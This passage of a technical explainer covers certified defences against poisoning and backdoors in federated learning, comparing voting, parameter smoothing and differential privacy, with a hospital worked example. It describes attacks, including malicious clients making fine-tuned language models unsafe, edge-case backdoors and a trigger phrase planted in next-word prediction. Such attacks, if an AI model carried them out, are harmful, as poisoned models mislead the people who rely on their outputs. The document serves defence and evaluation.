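Voting can also use secure aggregation within each group, but small groups provide little privacy. When hashing puts 1,000 clients into 500 groups, about 135 groups contain a single client, and the sum is that client's update. In a group of two, either member can work out the other's update. If averaging their updates moves a parameter from 0.40 to 0.42 and one client sent 0.10, the other must have sent −0.06.

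An attacker with 100 fake clients would have clients in about 91 groups and could read the updates of any honest client in those groups. Updates can reveal a good deal about a client's training data, so these honest clients would have less privacy than in an ordinary federated system.

Larger systems have the same problem if few clients take part in each round. On Reddit, Cao and colleagues had 160 users per group on average, but only 2.5% joined each round, so each sum contained four updates. A defender can make the groups larger, but this lowers the certified security level. With 50 clients in each group, 1,000 clients make 20 groups, which can certify a prediction against at most ten malicious clients instead of 250.

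The conflict is more direct in *CARVY-FL*, whose server needs each client's first update to form the groups. Nakada and colleagues call the method privacy-aware because the clients' images never leave their devices. But in every MNIST run, the clustering correctly sorted clients by the digits they held, so the updates reveal what kind of data each client has. A hospital's updates might similarly reveal which diseases it treats.

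Client-level differential privacy has the worst conflict of the three. Its certificate depends on the server clipping every update that exceeds the length limit, which the server can't do when updates are masked. Clients could clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious client would skip this step. If it sent an update 50 times longer than the limit, the noise would be far too small for the stated ε.

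Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their server sees the raw updates, so privacy is weaker than if each client added its own noise. They leave for future work the case where only the honest clients add noise. Cryptographic proofs that a hidden update is short enough may offer another way around the problem. The protected hardware in Google's newest keyboard training could presumably clip each phone's contribution without showing it to the operator. Either approach would add overhead and another component to trust.

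### The largest models certified so far

Parameter smoothing has been used to certify the smallest models. CRFL's published radii are all for logistic regression, and the largest of these models, which Xie and colleagues trained on the 47 classes of EMNIST, had 36,848 weights.

The differential privacy experiments went up to small neural networks. Xie and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers for digits and one with four for photographs. For tweets, they fed existing word representations into a two-layer LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time.

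Voting methods have scaled furthest. Cao and colleagues certified a 20-layer image classifier (ResNet20) on CIFAR-10 and a two-layer LSTM on the Reddit next-word task. The proof does not depend on model size, so the practical limits are the number of models to run and the amount of data in each group of clients.

Newer federated work has not moved to larger models. *CARVY-FL* (2026) uses a network with two convolutional layers on small greyscale images, which is simpler than the ResNet20 used in 2022. Much of the recent progress has been on pooled data. Rose and Oprea review certified defences in their October 2026 paper and mention federated learning only once, for the differential privacy certificate. Their own framework handles many more kinds of attack than earlier ones, but it is also for classification.

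Pretrained models, which Xie and colleagues used for photographs, might help, since a small group needs much less data to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch. But all the groups, or all the training runs, then share the same starting point. If the pretrained model already contains a backdoor, the clean model in the proof contains it too, so the certificate could be valid for a prediction the attacker chose.

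### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Clients that adapt a language model together usually exchange only a small part of it. In LoRA, a common technique, they freeze the original model and train a small set of added weights. The experiments in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) show that malicious clients can easily make such a model unsafe and that the usual statistical defences fail against them.

*Safe-FedLLM* instead trains a small classifier to detect malicious LoRA updates, and the server suppresses flagged updates. This worked on several language models and with different shares of malicious clients. However, a classifier trained for one base model may work poorly on another, and updates may drift during long training until the classifier no longer detects the malicious ones. The method also must inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide. The evidence is empirical,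 and no published certificate appears to cover this setting.

### Why free text needs a different guarantee

The Reddit model predicts only the next word, so the group models can vote on it like any other label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so if 20 honest models voted on whole replies, they would probably write 20 different ones, each with one vote, and there would be no lead to certify.

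The models can vote on one token at a time, but each token depends on the ones before it. If an attacker changes the third token, all the models continue from a different text, and the votes on the original fourth token no longer apply. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore defines two guarantees for pooled data, called stability and validity.

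Stability means that no token changes. If an attack cannot change the first token, the models vote on the second from the same text as before, and the same holds for each later token. The whole passage is therefore as secure as its least secure token. If the smallest lead in a sentence is 6 votes, the sentence is certified against two altered groups, even if the vote on every other token was unanimous. A close vote between interchangeable words, such as "use" and "apply", can therefore end the certified stretch.

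Validity means that an attacker cannot make the system produce a particular harmful output. The paper's example is cleaning advice, where it hardly matters whether the reply begins with "You" or "To" but matters a great deal whether it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Suppose 20 group models vote on a single-token dose, and "5" gets ten votes, "6" gets eight and "50" gets two. Switching one vote from "5" to "6" would tie them, so the dose is not stable against even one altered group.

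Making "50" win is harder because the attacker has to take votes from both leading answers. After four switches, "50" has six votes and the other two have at least seven each. It needs a fifth switch to tie. The certificate therefore guarantees that the dose won't become "50" if at most four groups are altered. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this limit for any chosen token.

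This protection covers only the outputs the defender has listed. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "add ammonia to the bleach" unless the list includes that wording. The protection therefore works better for outputs with a fixed format, such as the recipient and amount in a bank transfer that an AI agent is about to make, than for open conversation.

Ghitu and Wicker certified that an agent's tool calls (commands to other software) remain valid when up to 0.5% of the training data is altered. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens. In practical backdoor tests, voting reduced attack success from 40–48% to below 6%.

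Prediction takes a lot of computation. With 20 models, a 100-token reply takes 2,000 model evaluations, and the models' votes on each token must be combined before the next token can be generated. Fine-tuning only part of the model reduced the delay substantially but also weakened the guarantees.

The vote counting should carry over to federated learning if each client belongs to one fixed group, because a malicious client can then alter only one model. LoRA can keep storage manageable. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 20 separate copies would need 280 gigabytes. If each set of LoRA weights were 1% of the model's size, one frozen model and 20 sets would need about 17 gigabytes. Each group would still need enough clients to fine-tune a useful model, and nobody appears to have tested how many that takes.

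## Checking a certified claim and choosing a method

A claim such as "81% certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients" can be misleading in ways you can't tell from the number alone. The first checks below need only the finished models and some test inputs, and the later ones need more training.

### Recompute the certificates on triggered inputs

A tester adds a trigger to every test input, keeps the correct label for scoring, and recounts the votes. The tester should exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, as Nakada and colleagues do when they measure attack success. Certified accuracy may drop if the published figure came from clean inputs, which don't activate the backdoor.

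A test with a very faint trigger will show no drop, so the trigger should be one that an attacker would use. It need not be a patch on an image. For the phone-sensor data, Cao and colleagues set every twentieth feature to zero. For next-word prediction, they used the phrase "pasta from Astoria is", which the attacker wants the model to complete with "delicious".

The test is more informative if the tester first plants a backdoor in the system, using as many malicious clients as the claim allows. Certificates for the backdoor's target label are then a warning sign. If a triggered photo of a car is certified as "bird", either the trigger also fools models trained only by honest clients, or someone miscounted the votes.

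### Separate single predictions from averages

Suppose five group models vote on two photos, one client is malicious, and the correct label wins ties. On the first photo, models A and B are right, while C, D and E each give a different wrong label. On the second, D and E are right, while A, B and C each give a different wrong label. A malicious client in group A or B can overturn the vote on the first photo, and one in group D or E can overturn the vote on the second, but no single client can overturn both. Accuracy on the two photos is therefore at least 50%, even though neither photo can be certified individually.

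Some papers certify individual predictions, while others certify only average accuracy over a test set. *Run-Off Election* (2023), which concerns voting on pooled data, measures the share of inputs with their own certificate and contrasts this with work that certifies test accuracy "without certifying any specific data point". A patient whose scan the model has just classified needs the certificate for that scan. A reader can tell the two kinds of guarantee apart by asking which test inputs have certificates. If nobody can list them, the figure is a bound on average accuracy.

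An average over per-input certificates can hide the inputs that an attacker cares about. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but rarely sees. In the experiments, malicious clients labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and handwritten 7s in an unusual style as 1s. Few honest clients hold such examples, so their training does little to counteract the backdoor. The attack succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, and it got past norm clipping, added noise and Krum.

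Later work on pooled data found the same weakness in small groups of inputs. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), 126 poisoned examples caused 74% errors on one subgroup of CIFAR-10, while accuracy on the other images stayed about the same. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that susceptibility differed greatly between subgroups in census data, but only slightly in some synthetic datasets. Chen and colleagues still include edge-case backdoors among the attacks they describe in 2026.

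Voting is vulnerable to this because the winning label's lead tends to be small on rare inputs. Many groups have no client with similar examples, so their models' votes are effectively guesses. If 50 of 10,000 test images are 7s in the unusual style and none has a certificate, certified accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. The test set may also contain no such inputs, as was the case for the examples Wang and colleagues chose, and the tester then has to collect some.

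CRFL does not obviously help either. Xie and colleagues suggest it might cover edge-case attacks if we treat them as changes to whole examples. But swapping one handwritten digit for another usually changes the image by several times 1.29, the radius in the earlier MNIST example.

Evaluations should report certified accuracy by class and by subgroup. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* forms subgroups by matching known features, such as age or region, or by clustering the model's internal representations of the inputs. The worst subgroup's accuracy matters most, but it should be reported with the subgroup's size. For example, if 10 of 20 inputs have certificates, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Differences between classes also matter for certificates against altered test inputs. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes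 an attack that shrinks the average certified radius of one whole class by imperceptibly changing its training images.

### Count the chances of error

Voting with fixed groups involves no sampling, so its certificates have no statistical error. The other methods estimate vote shares, and each estimate can be wrong. CRFL accepts a 0.1% chance of error for each bound and uses two bounds per image. Over 5,000 MNIST images, an average of up to ten certificates could be wrong, and the output would not show which ones.

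Cao and colleagues use a stricter standard that covers the whole test set. Applying it to the CRFL example and splitting the allowed error among the ten digits raises the margin from 0.059 to 0.094. The radius then falls from 1.29 to about 1.09, a modest reduction in exchange for a 99.9% chance that all 5,000 certificates hold.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* points out that the total chance of error grows without limit as a deployed service keeps receiving inputs. The operator can instead limit it over a fixed number of predictions. For a million predictions, the margin is about 0.107 and the radius about 1.02. After those predictions, the operator draws new noisy copies and starts a new count.

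Drawing new copies also matters because CRFL uses the same 1,000 noisy copies of the model for every input, whereas Cohen and colleagues add fresh noise for each photo. The correction remains valid with shared copies, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky draw can make many certificates wrong at once. The proof also assumes that the input doesn't depend on the noise. An attacker who obtained the copies could search for an input on which they agree, even though most other noisy copies would not.

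To test for an unlucky draw, the tester repeats the vote with new noise. If an input gets certificates for different labels in the two draws, at least one certificate is wrong. A large change in the number of certificates means the sample is too small.

Certificates based on differential privacy need the same scrutiny. In their main plots, Xie and colleagues treat the average of 1,000 trained models as exact. When they allow for sampling error at 99% confidence, the largest number of malicious clients they can certify against generally falls.

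Leaving abstentions out of the denominator can also inflate certified accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 test images, 70 had a correct label and a certificate, and the method abstained on eight. Certified accuracy is 70%, but excluding the abstentions would raise it to 76%, so the tester should check that the denominator is the whole test set.

### Train the same group twice

The voting proof requires training to be deterministic. The paper on Finite Aggregation calls this "hardly an issue", since fixing the random seeds and the order of examples makes most algorithms deterministic.

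Fixed seeds may not make training reproducible on a graphics processor (GPU). Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time. Over thousands of training steps, a difference in the last digit can grow enough to change a model's vote.

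Cao and colleagues trained on GPUs but used different seeds for each of their 50 repetitions, so the results don't show whether the same seed gives the same model. How much models trained from the same seed differ depends on the hardware and software, and an operator has to measure it.

The test is to train one group twice with the same clients and seeds, then compare the two models' predictions. If they disagree on 2% of test inputs, then with 15 groups an average of 0.3 votes per input would change between two honest runs. That average is low, but the changes will mostly fall on difficult inputs, where the lead is already small. Many training frameworks have a slower deterministic mode that can prevent these changes.

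If the drift remains, the certificate still holds in a weaker form, much as it does for *CARVY-FL*. As long as the attacker cannot influence the rounding in other groups, the lead proves that the label would have been the same if the malicious groups had trained honestly. It does not prove that the label would be the same if every group were trained again.

Some failures do give the attacker influence. For example, if the server trains the groups one after another from a single random number generator, a malicious client that makes its group draw one extra number changes the training of every later group. Each group therefore needs its own generator.

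Client assignment must also be repeatable. Cao and colleagues used Python's built-in hash function on numeric user IDs. For text IDs, that function normally gives different results each time Python starts, so a restart could reshuffle all the clients.

### Attack the system within its stated limit

An attack test can expose a mistake in the proof, the code or the assumptions. The tester trains a clean system and records its certificates, then trains again with the same seeds and as many malicious clients as the claim allows. Every certified prediction should stay the same.

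*BackFed* (2025), a standardised collection of backdoor attacks on federated learning, is a convenient starting point. Chen and colleagues list attacks including Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parts of the network that change little during training, and A3FL, which adapts to the defence.

Comparing accuracy under attack with certified accuracy, as Xie and colleagues did, is a weak test. If an attack flipped 50 certified predictions out of 5,000, accuracy would drop by only one percentage point and could easily stay above the bound. The tester should compare the predictions one by one.

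What a flipped prediction proves depends on the method:

- With fixed groups, one flipped certified prediction proves an error somewhere, possibly in the repeatability of training.
- With parameter smoothing, one flip might be the small chance of error that the certificate allows. The tester should repeat the vote with more copies before concluding that something is wrong. The clean run must also scale the malicious client's honest update, as the theorem assumes.
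- With differential privacy, a flip in one trained model proves nothing. The tester has to compare averages over many runs.

A failed attack does not prove that a certificate is correct. Wang and colleagues proved that detecting a backdoor in a model is NP-hard, so no efficient method can work in every case unless P = NP. They also argue that gradient-based searches are unlikely to find backdoors on extremely rare inputs.

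Tests can also miss an entire type of attack. The tests of *CARVY-FL* included strong attacks on the vote but no malicious client that tries to rearrange the groups, which is where the proof has a gap. A tester should attack every step that uses information from clients.

For voting, a tester can also check the arithmetic quickly, without training, by switching any $m$ of the recorded votes to the runner-up and counting again. If this changes a prediction certified for $m$ clients, the code is wrong, most likely because it mishandles ties.

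### Ask what happened after certification

A certificate applies to one finished system, but operators often change a system after testing it. How much they have to redo depends on where the new information comes from.

Any further training with the clients requires new certificates. With voting, the operator recounts the votes, and the limit on malicious clients applies to everyone who has contributed since training began. A hospital that left last year still counts, because its influence may remain in its group's model. A client that returns under a new ID may be assigned to a second group, so it should count twice. With differential privacy, further rounds increase $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example with confidences of 0.8 and 0.1, the certificate covers ten malicious clients when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Doubling the number of rounds would raise $\varepsilon$ to about 0.14 and reduce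 the number of malicious clients covered to seven, even if the confidences stayed the same.

Training on the server's own clean data is easier to accommodate. If the server fine-tunes each group model separately, each one still depends only on its own clients, so the operator just recounts the votes. Differential privacy also survives any later processing that doesn't use the clients' data. Xie and colleagues argue more broadly that their certificates still hold when other defences are added, which is true for steps that follow the noise. But if the server replaces the sum with Krum before adding the noise, one client could change which update the server selects, and noise sized for an average would be too small.

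Merging the group models breaks a voting certificate. Compressing each one separately, as Cao and colleagues suggest, is safe if the operator recounts the votes afterwards. Training one small model to imitate them all loses the certificate, because every malicious client may have influenced that model. The certificate also doesn't cover a model that a hospital has adapted to its own patients, since the adapted model has not been certified itself.

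### A network of 30 hospitals

Suppose 30 hospitals train a model that labels chest scans as "no finding", "pneumonia" or "tuberculosis". Before training, they agree on 15 groups of two. For one new scan, 11 group models vote "pneumonia", three vote "no finding" and one votes "tuberculosis".

Ties go to the label that comes first in the list, which here is "no finding", so the certified security level is

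$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{11 - 3 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor = 3$$

Three malicious hospitals could at worst make the vote 8 to 6. Four could make it 7 to 7, and the tie would go to "no finding". If the operator decides before training that ties go to "pneumonia", the same vote is certified against four hospitals, but an 11 to 3 vote for "no finding" is certified against only three. This rule may be sensible if missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm.

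The limit is on the number of compromised hospitals, but one attack may compromise several. If six hospitals use the same imaging software, a breach of the supplier could compromise all six. They could overturn this vote if each were in a different group. If the network pairs them with each other, they occupy only three groups, and the certificate covers the breach. The network can safely do this because it fixes the groups before training and no client's updates affect them. The drawback is that the paired hospitals may have similar patients.

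For comparison, suppose the operator also applies the other two methods. Parameter smoothing would require a logistic regression, so suppose each record is a list of measurements with Euclidean length at most 1. With the training settings and vote shares from the MNIST example, the lead is large enough to withstand a gradient change of about 8 per tampered record at one of the 30 hospitals. Replacing a record and its label within this length limit can change the gradient by at most 2.8, so the certificate covers any such tampering at one hospital.

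For differential privacy, suppose the hospitals train for 100 rounds with noise 40 times the clipping limit, and the averages over many runs are at least 0.8 for the winner and at most 0.1 for the runner-up. The calculation of Saxena and colleagues, which uses the whole privacy curve, then covers two existing hospitals that turn malicious. The operator could make these statements about the scan:

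| Method | What the operator may say |
|---|---|
| Voting | If at most three hospitals manipulated their data or updates, in any way and in any round, honest training would have given the same label. |
| Parameter smoothing | If one hospital tampered with up to 5% of the records in each batch during one round, and scaled its update by at most ten, training on clean records would have given the same label, with 99.9% confidence. |
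| Differential privacy | If at most two hospitals turned malicious, the label with the highest average confidence over all possible training runs would have been the same, with 99% confidence. |

Ranking these statements by the number of hospitals would be a mistake, because each certificate covers an attack that the other does not. The voting certificate covers one hospital that sends arbitrary updates in every round, which the smoothing certificate does not. If a tampered batch from a shared supplier reached all 30 hospitals, and they trained on it for one round and then deleted it, voting would guarantee nothing because every group might be affected. The smoothing certificate would hold if the batch made up at most about 4% of the records in each hospital's training that round and the hospitals did not scale their updates.

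The differential privacy guarantee would not apply to a single installed model, and the hospitals are unlikely to reach a confidence of 0.8 anyway, because after the server divides by 30, the noise on each parameter would be 1.3 times the maximum length the server accepts for a whole update.

### Which method suits which federation

Voting with fixed groups is the best choice when an attacker may fully control some clients and the output is a label. It makes no assumption about the attack, works with neural networks and has no statistical error. The hospital network should use it if two hospitals have enough data to train a useful model. If they don't, ten groups of three would give each model more data and let each group aggregate updates with a median. But even a unanimous vote would then be certified against at most five malicious hospitals, or four if the runner-up wins ties, compared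 with seven for 15 groups.

Voting also suits a phone service, if the service controls registration and can query all the models on a server. It works poorly when only a few clients hold each kind of data, because most groups will never learn that kind. It also fails when tampered records are spread thinly over nearly all the clients.

Parameter smoothing suits that last case better, particularly for lenders or hospitals that trust each other's software but not every record. The model should be simple and the records scaled to a known length. The method trains only one model, so accuracy can stay close to that of ordinary training. Its drawback is that the operator has to guess the attacker's settings. An operator who needs a neural network should describe the method as a defence without a certificate.

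Differential privacy makes most sense for very large populations, where the server can spread the noise over thousands of clients, and for services that already use it to protect personal data. Xie and colleagues suggest using their certificates to compare training algorithms before deployment, which may be the most practical use. The operator repeats the training on public or simulated data, picks the algorithm that tolerates the largest number of malicious clients, and then trains once on real clients. The final model is still differentially private, but its individual predictions have no certificates.

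An operator can also combine voting with differentially private noise. Voting allows any training algorithm inside the groups, so each group could add the noise and keep the voting certificate, as long as the noise is repeatable. The server would have to keep the random seeds secret, since anyone who knew them could subtract the noise. Small groups would again lose a lot of accuracy.

For some systems, none of the three is suitable. In a federation of two, an honest member cannot outvote a malicious one, and a group fine-tuning a chatbot has no established certificate to use. The operator can still combine robust aggregation with attack tests, and should then report each attack tested and its success rate, without calling the model certified.
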